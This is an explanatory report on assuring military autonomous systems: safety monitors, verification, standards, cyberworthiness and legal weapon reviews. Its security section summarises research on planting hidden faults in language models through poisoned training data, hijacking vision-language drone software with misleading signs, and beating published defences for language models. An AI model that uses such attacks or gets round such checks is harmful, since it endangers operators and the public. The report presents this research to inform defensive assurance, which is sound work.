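Some monitors check the neural network itself. *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* (Camacho, 2026) describes "guardrails" that reject corrupted sensor data, check whether an output is plausible and switch to simpler software when the network's confidence is too low. Camacho works for a company that sells software-testing tools, but the techniques are well established. However, a network can report high confidence in a wrong output. For cases like the survey drone's, a study cited by Aniculaesei proposed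 a runtime monitor for choosing emergency landing sites in cities. A monitor that checked only confidence might still let the drone land on the sunbathers if the network wrongly classified the grass as clear with high confidence. A heat camera would provide more independent evidence, but it would be less useful when the ground is as warm as skin.

The monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. A truck in a depot can brake, but a drone above a crowd can't simply turn off its motors. Its monitor has to act while the drone can still reach a safe landing place.

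### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody tested. The method is well established for conventional code. DO-333, a supplement to the aircraft software standard, lets developers replace some tests with proofs, and Aniculaesei cites experience with this at Airbus and Dassault. The US Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

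A small example shows how a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose the truck brakes whenever the score 0.8*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.3*c* exceeds 0.5, where *a*, *b* and *c* are sensor readings. For some class of obstacle, *a* lies between 0.7 and 0.9, *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, and *c* between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible score is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70,

so the truck always brakes for these obstacles. Verification tools for neural networks do something similar through every layer. The calculated ranges tend to widen as they go, so a tool may fail to prove a property that the network in fact has.

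Mathematical proof works best when engineers can define the danger in numbers. In 2017, researchers used the Reluplex tool to prove properties of small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks receive a few quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so engineers can define "close and straight ahead" exactly.

No comparable formula identifies all the images that contain a person. For the truck's network, a tool can more easily prove that the network will still detect the soldier in one particular photograph if every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent. This proof is useful evidence about resistance to camera noise, but it does not cover the same soldier turned sideways, which changes many pixels by far more than 1 per cent.

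The truck's monitor is therefore a better candidate for proof than its network. Engineers could prove that if the scanner reports an object within stopping distance, the software always sends the brake command within a tenth of a second. They would still need trials to show that the scanner reports real people and that the brakes work on gravel.

### New standards for machine learning

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It sets out a development process for components that finish learning before they enter service, so it does not cover aircraft that learn in flight. The standard was still unpublished in late 2025, so a project team that cites it should check whether its copy is a draft or the final edition.

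The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels: systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with them, and more advanced automation. Its 2024 concept paper covers the first two levels. In it, EASA asks for "learning assurance", with evidence about data, training and verification much like that in AMLAS. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, open for comment until February 2026. These also cover only the first two levels, so they leave out much of what makes a fully autonomous drone hard to approve. EASA's rules do not bind DASA, but an Australian applicant could propose using them for non-deterministic flight, which STANAG 4671 excludes.

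ISO and IEC are doing more general work. Their technical report TR 5469, which the maritime collision-avoidance analysis used, only gives advice, but they have been developing it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. For road vehicles, ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. PAS 8800 is therefore the most immediately useful of these documents for the Army's truck, provided the Army supplies its own data on dust, mud and camouflage.

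### Decision-support systems and technical integrity

A decision-support system recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. It might mark vehicles in a drone's video that look like rocket launchers. Because such software doesn't directly control a machine, engineers can easily give it a lower criticality index than a truck's braking software, and so analyse it less.

Zena Assaad and Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth argue that AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) erode technical integrity, meaning equipment's fitness, safety and environmental compliance. Their article, *AI-DSS and the Erosion of Technical Integrity*, is part of the Australian Army Research Centre's special issue on military AI. Assaad and Dorsey make a closely related but more general argument. They write that weapon systems are safety-critical, so militaries traditionally develop them through systems engineering,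 which checks requirements, design and performance at each stage. Developers have built AI decision support outside that process, often with methods from commercial software, where a company can release a product early and correct it later, but errors in a system that helps choose targets may kill people before they are corrected.

Assaad and Dorsey accept that testing methods have to change for AI, but reject the claim that traditional engineering is now useless. They also warn that a system's purpose can change over time. Project Maven, an American programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Tests of how well it found vehicles in video would not have shown whether it was fit to recommend attacks on them.

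Human review of every recommendation is a good reason to require less rigorous safety evidence if the reviewer has time and an independent source of information, but a weak one if the reviewer is an analyst with 20 seconds and only the system's own display. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly notes that errors in these systems can lead directly to the use of force even when a human remains formally in control.

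The argument's evidence is also weaker than its reasoning. Assaad and Dorsey rely heavily on reports about Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, and they themselves attribute the problem more to how the military used the systems than to their design. The reports contain too little detail about the engineering to show that better engineering would have prevented the harm. They also don't include a comparison with how often analysts working without AI chose the wrong target.

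The most practical objection to slow testing is that delay can also cause harm. If a tool would help analysts notice a school beside a target, people could die because it arrived a year later. The United States has gone far to avoid such delays. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that a Pentagon strategy requires the adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that a board can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The article argues that operators won't trust a model if nobody has established how it fails, and may bypass it. Early limited use alongside the old method would provide some of the benefit while producing evidence.

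Manoj Harjani, who writes on testing in the same special issue, also co-wrote *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* with Hepworth and others (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls for human users to take part in testing throughout a system's life. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. If analysts have two minutes for each recommendation and catch 60 per cent of the errors, 20 get through. If they have 20 seconds and catch 20 per cent, 40 get through. A test of the software alone would give the same score in both cases.

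Trials with people are slow, expensive and usually small. Analysts who know they are in a trial may also be more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. Testers can reduce the cost by first using automated tests to find the kinds of mistake the software makes, and then showing those mistakes to analysts.

### What an update does to an approval

An approval applies to the system that the authority examined. DASA's *Defence Aviation Safety Design Requirements Manual* sets requirements for a particular configuration, role and operating environment, so a change to any of these can undermine the evidence. MIL-STD-882E requires officials to accept a risk again if experience in service shows that the risk has changed.

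Retraining a neural network may change no code, but it can change millions of the network's parameters and therefore its response to any image. Its average performance may improve while its performance in an important situation gets worse. For example, an infantry unit might reasonably prefer an old network that missed 20 people in 10,000 encounters to a retrained one that misses 10, if eight of those 10 are kneeling soldiers whom the old network detected.

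Not all the evidence is lost. A change-impact analysis works out which parts of the safety case depend on the part that changed:

| Change to the truck | Evidence that still counts | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New map display on a separate computer | Nearly everything | Proof that the computers really are separate |
| Faster computer, same network | Records of data and training | Timing, and outputs on a fixed set of images |
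| Retrained network, same task | Brakes, monitor, most fault analysis | Verification of the network and a sample of staged encounters |
| New camera | Brakes, much of the hazard analysis | Relevance of the data, training, verification |
| Driving at night | Daytime results | The operating context and everything that follows from it |

The same network can behave differently on another computer. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* cites an experiment in which a language model answered one prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the computer grouped its calculations, and all 1,000 matched once the researchers fixed this. The test did not involve a military system, and the differences may have been harmless, but the result suggests that two AUKUS partners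 with the same software should check its behaviour on both countries' hardware.

Regulators could avoid a full new approval after every retraining by approving a plan for updates in advance, as the US medical device regulator does. The plan would state what may change, which tests a new version must pass and when the supplier must return for a full assessment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a compatible approach for the US military, in which maintaining assurance is a separate phase that continues through operations. Users may need checking as well as software. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units using AI decision support be certified regularly.

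A test plan needs a rule against repeated attempts. A network that misses one person in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 test encounters without a miss. If the supplier trains and submits ten equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 40 per cent. The tester should keep the test data secret, record every attempt and replace the data regularly.

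Systems that keep learning in service are harder to approve, because each may soon differ from the version that passed the tests and from the others in the fleet. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification of such systems may lose its certainty in conditions that testers never tried. Camacho describes a way to avoid much of this problem. One copy of the network controls the machine while a second copy learns, and the second replaces the first only after it meets defined criteria. A truck in the field would need to carry or receive enough test data to apply those criteria, or else keep its old network until it returned to base.

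## How is an autonomous system shown to be secure against attack?

A drone that flies 30,000 hours without losing control has a good accident record, but that record does not establish how likely an attack is to succeed. Nobody may have attacked it in those hours, or somebody may have tried, failed and learned enough to succeed next time.

Spare equipment also gives less protection against an attacker than against random failure. Two flight computers will rarely both fail at random on the same flight. But if they run the same software, an attacker could use a single flaw to disable both, and every other aircraft in the fleet would have the same flaw.

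Estimates of how fast attackers work also go out of date. In 2026 the federal government warned its agencies that advanced AI was shortening attack timelines from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

A useful security result describes the attackers as well as the outcome, for example "four specialists with the source code could not take control of the boat in six weeks". The result applies only to that version of the software and the methods those four people knew, so somebody has to repeat the test from time to time.

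### Where an autonomous system is exposed

| Part | What an attacker might achieve | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Block commands or send false ones | Trials under interference; proof that the vehicle rejects commands from strangers |
| Satellite navigation | Deny the vehicle its position or give it a false one | Trials with false positions; comparison with a second source |
| Sensors | Hide an object or make one appear | Trials against people who are trying to deceive the system |
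| Training data | Teach the network a hidden mistake | Records of where each batch of data came from |
| Model | Copy it to study its weaknesses, or alter it | Access records; a check that the installed file is the approved one |
| Supply chain | Plant a flaw before delivery | Supplier checks; a full list of parts and software |
| Updates | Spread altered software through the fleet | Digital signatures; the ability to go back to an earlier version |

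Ordinary cyber security aims mostly to keep intruders out of computers. This helps protect the link, the supply chain and the updates, but it does much less to protect the sensors. An attacker can place a misleading object in front of a camera without breaking into any computer, and the computers on board will still process the image as designed.

### Cyberworthiness

Defence calls its security standard "cyberworthiness", by analogy with airworthiness and seaworthiness. Coyle, then Defence's head of information warfare, said in a 2021 talk, *Australia's Defence and National Security*, that traditional cyber security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, while cyberworthiness means surviving an enemy's actions and completing the mission. The minehunting boat would be judged on whether it could finish its search, or at least get home, with its link jammed and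 one of its computers compromised.

Suppliers encounter the idea of cyberworthiness mainly in their contracts. The Department of Defence's *Table of Changes v5.1 v5.2* (2024) added "Cyberworthiness" and "As Secure As Reasonably Practicable" to the glossary of its main equipment contract. The second term resembles the SFARP test but is harder to apply. The *Code of Practice* from the IET, a British-based engineering institution, says that reasonably practicable risk reduction "is not easily defined for cyber security". An agency can compare the price of a parachute with the deaths it would prevent because it has a crash rate, but it has no such rate for attacks.

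Version 5.3 of the contract, the Department of Defence's *ASDEFCON (Strategic Materiel) Part 3*, included these requirements for suppliers:

- a cyber security case report for each system
- a plan for cyber risks in the supply chain
- no software or digital equipment from a supplier whose risk is medium or higher, unless Defence agrees in writing.

In June 2026 Defence made a previously optional clause standard, according to the Department of Defence's *Change Log ASDEFCON (Strategic Materiel) Version 5.4* (2026). The clause provides for Defence to reassess security after a major change and at set intervals, which might range from six months to three years. Version 5.4 also revises the definition of cyberworthiness and refers to a Defence assessment framework dated 27 November 2025.

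The drafting notes in version 5.3 of the template say that Defence will probably be unable to show bidders the classified threats until it has narrowed the field. A company offering an existing boat will therefore have designed it, and perhaps priced it, without knowing what the Navy expects it to withstand. The template also assumes that the contractor will spend ten person-days helping Defence obtain the first security approval and one person-day a quarter after that. Project teams can change these figures, and they should increase the quarterly one if the boat's sonar classifier changes every quarter, because one day is barely enough to review a set of test results.

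### The Information Security Manual

The technical controls come from the Information Security Manual, which the Australian Signals Directorate updates regularly. The September 2026 edition covers operational technology (computers that run physical equipment) as well as office systems, according to the directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026). The manual sets out six steps: define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system to operate, and monitor it. The official who authorises the system accepts the risks that remain.

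Defence has not followed this process well. The national auditor, ANAO, reported in 2024 that the department's arrangements were "partly effective". Only 5 per cent of Defence's information systems were in its authorisation register, and 47 per cent of those had an expired accreditation or none. None of the five systems the auditors examined closely complied with the rules.

Authorisations took 285 days on average in the year to September 2021. At that pace, a supplier who retrained the boat's classifier every quarter would have produced three newer versions before the first was approved. Defence accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations and later introduced its new framework, so the process may have improved. The audit covered information systems in general and did not measure how vehicles or weapons fared.

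### Continuous monitoring and secure test environments

In its 2026 industry strategy, the Australian Department of Defence calls for "continuous and constant monitoring" of equipment from design to disposal. It expects the strictest thresholds for high-value and operationally critical systems but does not publish the thresholds.

An autonomous system is hard to monitor when its operators can't communicate with it. An undersea vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for days, so its operators have to rely on logs they read after it returns. Logs of network traffic would not show that someone had deceived the sonar, so the vehicle would also need to keep raw sensor data, at least from moments when its sensors disagreed.

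The same strategy requires simulators and other synthetic test environments to be secure. An attacker with a copy of the boat's simulator could practise against it indefinitely without being noticed, and one who could alter the test data might get a flawed version approved. Simulators are especially important for security because some trials are difficult to hold outdoors. False satellite signals used in a trial, for instance, might also reach airliners. Software that detects false satellite positions is among the capabilities that the government wants to "grow" in Australian industry, a category it reserves for those that companies are unlikely to develop without public money.

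### Security rules for military aircraft

For certified drones, DASA supplements STANAG 4671 with its cyber security requirements for crewed aircraft. STANAG 4671 also omits control station security and deliberate interference with the data link. DASA expects project teams to address both "robustly" but prescribes no design requirement for either, even though the link gives access to most of the aircraft's controls.

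The *Cyber Security* chapter of DASA's design manual sets out requirements but only recommends them while wider Defence cyber policy matures. On a web page also titled *Cyber Security*, DASA concludes that its existing rules do not adequately treat cyber hazards to flight. It has drafted a regulation, *DASR.CYBER (EASA-based version)*, that would require organisations to run a formal system for managing information security. Units and companies can follow the draft voluntarily for now.

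DASA's recommended method is DO-326A, a civil aviation standard from 2014 that Europe publishes as ED-202A. For the 120 kg surveillance aircraft, a team might apply it to the laptop that technicians plug in for maintenance:

1. **Define the security environment.** The laptop stays in a locked room, but contractors use it and it sometimes connects to the internet.
2. **Identify attack paths.** Harmful software could pass from the internet to the laptop and from there to the flight computer.
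3. **Assess the consequences for safety.** The aircraft might ignore its boundary and crash in the town.
4. **Evaluate the threat, given existing protection.** The flight computer accepts only signed software, so an attacker would also need the signing key.
5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable,** by weighing the severity of the harm against the difficulty of the attack.

A security analysis uses the difficulty of an attack where a safety analysis uses probability. This is sensible, but competent assessors can disagree about how difficult an attack is, and the difficulty changes when somebody publishes a new technique or steals a key.

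DO-356A gives detailed methods for the assessment, and DO-355 covers aircraft in service. DASA's chapter cites the original 2014 edition of DO-355, while Britain's military regulator uses the later DO-355A, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *RA 1202*. There is also a successor to DO-326A, described in the *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper* from AFuzion, which sells services in this field. An applicant should agree with DASA which editions apply before starting work.

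Applicants can rely only partly on foreign approvals. DO-326A lets each authority set its own threshold for an acceptable risk, and DASA requires Australian applicants to reconsider every risk that a foreign authority accepted, because the SFARP duty has no such threshold. Once they have done this, applicants can use security assessments made for Europe's civil regulator or Britain's military one. They cannot rely on American certifications. In about 2021 DASA could not find out how the US Air Force and Army dealt with security risks, and had too little information about the Navy's method. American practice may have changed since, and many of the ADF's aircraft come from the United States, so the chapter needs updating on this point.

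### Civil rules for vehicles and AI

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in January 2021, is a clearer model for the Army's supply truck. Under it, a national authority first certifies, for up to three years, the manufacturer's system for managing cyber security, and then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks, test its protections, monitor vehicles already sold for attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates.

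Unlike DASA's recommendations, Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, but it sets no minimum time that a vehicle must resist an attack. Zenzic's *Cyber Legal Report* (2022), on self-driving vehicles in Britain, notes that new kinds of attack are hard to identify as hazards beforehand. It suggests that vehicles may eventually have to respond to attacks automatically. The software that decides how to respond would also need to be assured, because reacting to a false alarm at 60 km/h could be as dangerous as an attack.

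The Australian Signals Directorate has published advice on securing AI itself with its American, British and other partners. Voluntary guidance from May 2025 advises organisations to know where their data came from, use digital signatures to check that nobody has changed it, and watch for drift, which occurs when real-world data no longer resembles the training data. Further guidance from December 2025, also voluntary, covers AI in operational technology and recommends human oversight and a way to fail safely.

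In an experiment published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden fault in language models of different sizes by adding 250 harmful documents to their training data. This worked on every model, including one with 13 billion parameters that was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The origin of data therefore matters, because a buyer can't assume that a huge dataset dilutes a few bad items. However, the experiment used text and a fairly harmless fault, and image networks may behave differently.

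### How well do defences for machine vision hold up?

Researchers have known from laboratory work for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, reported the first large-scale test of such attacks against the traffic-sign readers in commercial cars. Some attacks from the academic literature worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. However, most did not transfer to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

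The likely reason was that many cars remember a sign once they have recognised it, a feature that probably had nothing to do with security. Hiding a sign from such a car is difficult because the attacker has to fool the camera continuously as the car approaches, but an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to fool it only briefly. The same memory in the Army's truck would make it harder to conceal a person from the truck, but easier to halt a convoy by making the truck detect a person who isn't there.

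Newer systems that combine vision with language can also be attacked with written text, because they can read it. In a study led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and published in late 2025, researchers placed misleading signs in the camera's view. The signs misled software choosing a drone's emergency landing site in up to 68 per cent of attempts, and software tracking objects from the air in up to 96 per cent. A laser scanner could help protect a drone like the one on the riverbank, because it measures the shape of whatever is on the ground and cannot read signs.

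Several defences exist, but their developers' own results are a poor guide to their strength. In October 2025 a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Defences for image networks have a similar history.

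Breaking defences is also becoming automated. In early 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether AI agents could defeat published defences for image classifiers without help. Their agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13 per cent of those in real research code. The lower result doesn't show that the other 87 per cent are sound, because it reflects the skill of an early-2025 agent, and current agents are far more capable programmers.

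An Australian buyer should ask who attacked the defence and whether the attackers knew how it worked. The buyer learns very little if the supplier only ran a fixed set of old attacks.

### Limits on foreign-made drones

A drone's maker can be a security concern even if nobody has found a flaw in the product. The Strategist's *Australia is flying blind on Chinese drone data* points to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The article focuses mainly on DJI, the Chinese company that leads the civil drone market. iTnews has reported that Australian government bodies held more than 3,100 DJI units.

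iTnews' *Australian critical infrastructure operators urged to move off Chinese tech* reports that Defence suspended its use of DJI products in 2023 and that Home Affairs said it was working with Defence on a review. Three Australian companies have since each delivered 100 light drones to the ADF. In *Australian Government looks inwards to drop Chinese-made DJI drones*, Shephard says it understands that at least some Australian-made drones will replace DJI aircraft in government agencies.

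The secretary of Home Affairs can issue binding security directions to the rest of the federal government. The Department of Home Affairs lists them in *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. One requires agencies to look for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy technology, according to International Business Times Australia's *Home Affairs orders tech audit to counter foreign interference threats*. Another, dated 22 October 2025, requires them to remove anything on a central deny list but allows exemptions, Cyber Daily reported.

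These directions evidently did not amount to a partial ban on Chinese drone companies, since The Strategist was still calling for one in 2026. In its submission to a Home Affairs consultation on drone security that year, DJI (2026) asked for "effective, proportionate" rules and noted that Australian emergency services use its products to track bushfires. The United States has gone further and barred approval of all new foreign-made drone models.

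State police and fire services are mostly outside the federal rules. According to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), state agencies must apply the framework only when they hold or access Commonwealth-classified material. A state fire service could therefore lawfully keep flying a drone model that a federal agency had to stop using.

An agency that switched to an Australian drone might also have to produce its own safety evidence, or fly over fewer people, because CASA's list of drones assessed for softening an impact contained only DJI models in June 2026. An Australian label doesn't show that a drone is secure, since its radio or flight controller may come from anywhere. A parts list, an inspection of the software and a record of what data the drone transmits would be better evidence of security than the country of manufacture.

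### When the link is lost

Safety and security engineers can reach opposite conclusions about the same event. For example, the surveillance aircraft might lose its data link during a four-hour flight over a harbour. It can't distinguish a failed radio from jamming, and it has three options.

| Response | Why it may be the safest | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The route and landing area are prepared | Someone who wants the aircraft gone, or who follows it to find the base |
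| Land nearby | The flight ends before the aircraft can stray | Someone who wants to capture it and its images |
| Continue | It makes no sudden change of course near other aircraft | Someone who has given it a false position and wants nobody to correct it |

Accident records support landing as the response to a lost link if the link rarely fails. If it failed once every 200 flight hours, and one emergency landing in 500 injured somebody, the aircraft would injure someone about once in 100,000 hours. With the same aircraft and landing software, an attacker who jammed the link on every four-hour flight would raise that to once in 2,000 hours, 50 times as often.

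A better rule could have the aircraft circle for a minute in case the link comes back, and meanwhile compare its satellite position with a second source, such as landmarks on a stored map. If the two agree, it flies home; otherwise, it uses the source it can still trust to reach a landing place the unit has already checked. Encrypted storage would make a captured aircraft less valuable.

DASA expects an aircraft that loses its control link to fly home on a planned route, which makes it easier for others to avoid but also easier to ambush. A unit could prepare five routes and let the aircraft select one, but it would have to check the ground beneath all five and tell controllers to keep them all clear.

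DASA wants designers of armed aircraft to consider making the weapons switch to a predetermined safe state when the link fails. An enemy could then disarm the aircraft by jamming the link. Switching to a safe state is probably the right choice near a harbour full of civilians, but in a war it could make the weapons less effective.

*Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, warns that unmanaged conflicts among the three can create new ways for a system to fail. Dstl found no worked examples of how to combine the analyses, and commissioned one. A shared vocabulary would be a start, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Regulatory Article 5890* matches terms in DO-326A with their safety equivalents. For example, a "security measure" corresponds to what a safety engineer calls a mitigation, control or barrier.

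In Australia, different officials assess the surveillance aircraft's safety and its security, and each group could approve a lost-link rule (what the aircraft does when it loses its control link) that the other would reject. The Accountable Officer under the AI policy is well placed to choose between the rules. The choice should be recorded before the first flight, along with the type of attacker the chosen rule would help, so that the unit knows what to watch for.

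## How is an autonomous weapon checked against the law of war?

Before Australia brings a new weapon into service, government lawyers have to determine whether its use would break international law. This legal review is separate from the safety and security approvals.

The reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to examine how it selects targets as well as what its warhead does to them. A soldier with a rifle selects the target, so the reviewer of a rifle can concentrate on what the bullet does. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

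### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the law of war. Under Article 36, a member country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also applies in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that the drafters did not define the key terms and that countries still disagree about them.

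Reviewing new weapons is left to each country because a proposal by some countries for an international body to assess them failed, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recounts. More than 170 countries have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined but do conduct them.

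### How Australia reviews a weapon

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) required staff to consult Defence Legal, the department's lawyers, whenever they studied, developed, bought or adopted a new or "materially modified" weapon. Staff had to consult the lawyers at every formal decision gate, and the legal review had to come before the weapon entered service. The instruction was set to run until July 2023, so a project team should check which version now applies.

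The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 AI policy adds a requirement to seek early legal advice when a weapon uses AI. The advice must identify the stage or stages at which a review is necessary, so one weapon may need several reviews. Early advice can also avoid a costly redesign. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* advertised training for companies on building in legal safeguards during research, long before the formal review.

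A single official can do the review, because Article 36 does not require a committee. According to Buchan, reviewers need expertise in all the international law that binds their country and enough technical understanding to interpret test results and specifications. In practice, they have to work closely with engineers and other specialists.

Guidance released with the 2020 instruction refers reviewers to a list of treaties and to particular articles of the Protocol. Together with the general rule of distinction, these lead to seven questions:

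| Question | A weapon that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Has a treaty banned it? | A laser designed to blind people permanently |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | A bullet designed to leave wounds that surgeons cannot treat |
| Can users aim it at a military target and limit its effects? | A rocket that usually lands kilometres off target |
| Distinction: can users attack military targets without attacking civilians? | A munition that dives at any warm engine |
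| Proportionality: can users avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage? | A munition for use in towns that takes no account of people near its target |
| Precautions: can users check the target, choose the least harmful method and call off the attack? | A munition that hunts for ten hours and cannot be recalled |
| Will it cause widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment? | A chemical that kills forests for decades |

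The answers to the first three questions depend mostly on the weapon's design, while distinction, proportionality and precautions depend much more on where and how people use it. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) says a thorough review covers both, based on the weapon's normal or expected use.

A reviewer can find the weapon unlawful, lawful, or lawful under certain conditions. The Lieber Institute article argues that a finding of "unlawful" should override any advice in favour of using the weapon. Officials may still reject a lawful weapon on grounds such as cost or ethics. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) includes a promise not to deploy any capability that Australia cannot use lawfully. A favourable review doesn't make every attack with the weapon lawful, so commanders still have to judge each one.

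### A munition that recognises vehicles

In a fictional example, the Army is considering a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The operator marks a search area, sets a time limit and selects a target type, here tracked armoured vehicles. A neural network examines the camera images, and the munition attacks the first match without further approval. No treaty bans such a weapon and its warhead is ordinary, so the review will depend mainly on how well the munition recognises vehicles.

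The manufacturer reports "95 per cent accuracy". That figure is of little use to the reviewer, because it combines missed tanks, which are a military problem, with attacks on civilian cars, which are a legal one. The reviewer needs separate error rates for each kind of terrain, as well as the number of civilian vehicles the munition is likely to meet there. The results might look like this:

| Terrain | Armoured vehicles recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for armoured ones | Civilian vehicles per armoured vehicle | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
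|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 95% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Farmland | 90% | 1 in 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Town | 80% | 1 in 100 | 200 | 71% |

In farmland, for each armoured vehicle in the area, the munition makes 0.90 correct matches and 20 × 1/500 = 0.04 wrong ones, so about 4 per cent of its matches (0.04 ÷ 0.94) are wrong. In the town, the network rejects 99 per cent of civilian vehicles, but there are so many of them that most attacks would still hit one.

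Testers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, without a single mistake, to support the desert figure with 95 per cent confidence. The reviewer would also need results for some harder cases:

- **Ambulances.** Armies build some ambulances on the same tracked hulls as troop carriers. The law protects ambulances, but a network trained to recognise hulls may classify them as targets, and a painted red cross may not show up on a heat camera.
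- **Crews who have surrendered.** The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Testers should see what the munition does when a crew is standing beside its vehicle with raised hands.
- **Vehicles in poor view.** Mud, smoke, trees and camouflage nets may increase both kinds of error.
- **Civilians who arrive late.** One test suggested by Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, is whether a weapon can abort when other objects come within range of the explosion.

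Suppose the warhead is dangerous within 20 metres and the munition can't turn away in the last two seconds of its dive. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers 30 metres in that time, so the munition should abort if it detects a car within 50 metres of the target just before those two seconds begin. On a busy highway, it might never be able to attack.

With these results, the reviewer would probably find the munition lawful in open desert, subject to conditions, and unlawful for this kind of use in towns. The conditions might include:

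- a recent count showing no more than two civilian vehicles for each armoured one
- a small search area and a limit of 20 minutes, so that the count does not go out of date
- an operator who checks the video before each attack if tracked ambulances may be nearby
- an automatic abort when a car comes within 50 metres
- another review if the manufacturer retrains the network.

Farmland is the hardest case because the law of war sets no maximum error rate. Sanders argues that someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, what performance counts as compliance. One way to start is to compare the munition with the alternatives, because commanders must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when they choose a weapon. If a crewed helicopter could do the same job and hit the wrong vehicle in only 1 per cent of attacks, the Army would struggle to justify the munition.

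### The 2019 system of control

In 2019 Australia gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a paper that Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists as "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Its central idea is that people control a weapon through many decisions over its whole life, so a person does not necessarily have to approve each strike. Devitt and Copeland list its nine stages, which might apply to the munition as follows:

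| Stage | Control on the munition |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Treaties and Defence policy limit what the Army may buy |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers build in the automatic abort |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers measure its errors, and lawyers review the results |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The Army accepts it and trains operators |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Commanders decide whether it suits the operation |
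| 6. Weapon use parameters | Officers set the search area, time limit and vehicle type |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Operators practise with the current software and limits |
| 8. Strategic and military controls on force | Rules of engagement fix who may launch it, and where |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Analysts check what it hit and report any errors |

Sanders, a former Army legal officer, points out that even a rifle is subject to controls like these, from the decision to buy it to the orders on when soldiers may fire. With good enough controls, a fully autonomous strike could be lawful without any human intervention after launch.

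Proportionality is the hardest rule to satisfy in this way, because the military value of destroying a vehicle changes during a battle. Destroying an armoured vehicle that blocks a bridge may be vital at noon but irrelevant an hour later, once the troops have crossed elsewhere. The munition's camera can't detect that change. Sanders suggests restrictions, set when the weapon is programmed or deployed, that prevent strikes where nobody can properly assess such factors. The 20-minute limit would reduce the problem but not remove it.

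Sanders also sees two weaknesses in the system. It largely describes what modern militaries already do, so a military could claim to follow it without doing anything new about autonomy. It also spreads responsibility widely, and people at each stage may assume that someone else has dealt with the law. For example, designers might leave out the abort function because they expect commanders to keep the munition away from roads, while commanders use the munition near roads because they believe it has an abort function. Clear responsibilities and a legal standard for each stage would help, but the 2026 AI policy does not set such standards.

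### Can one review be enough?

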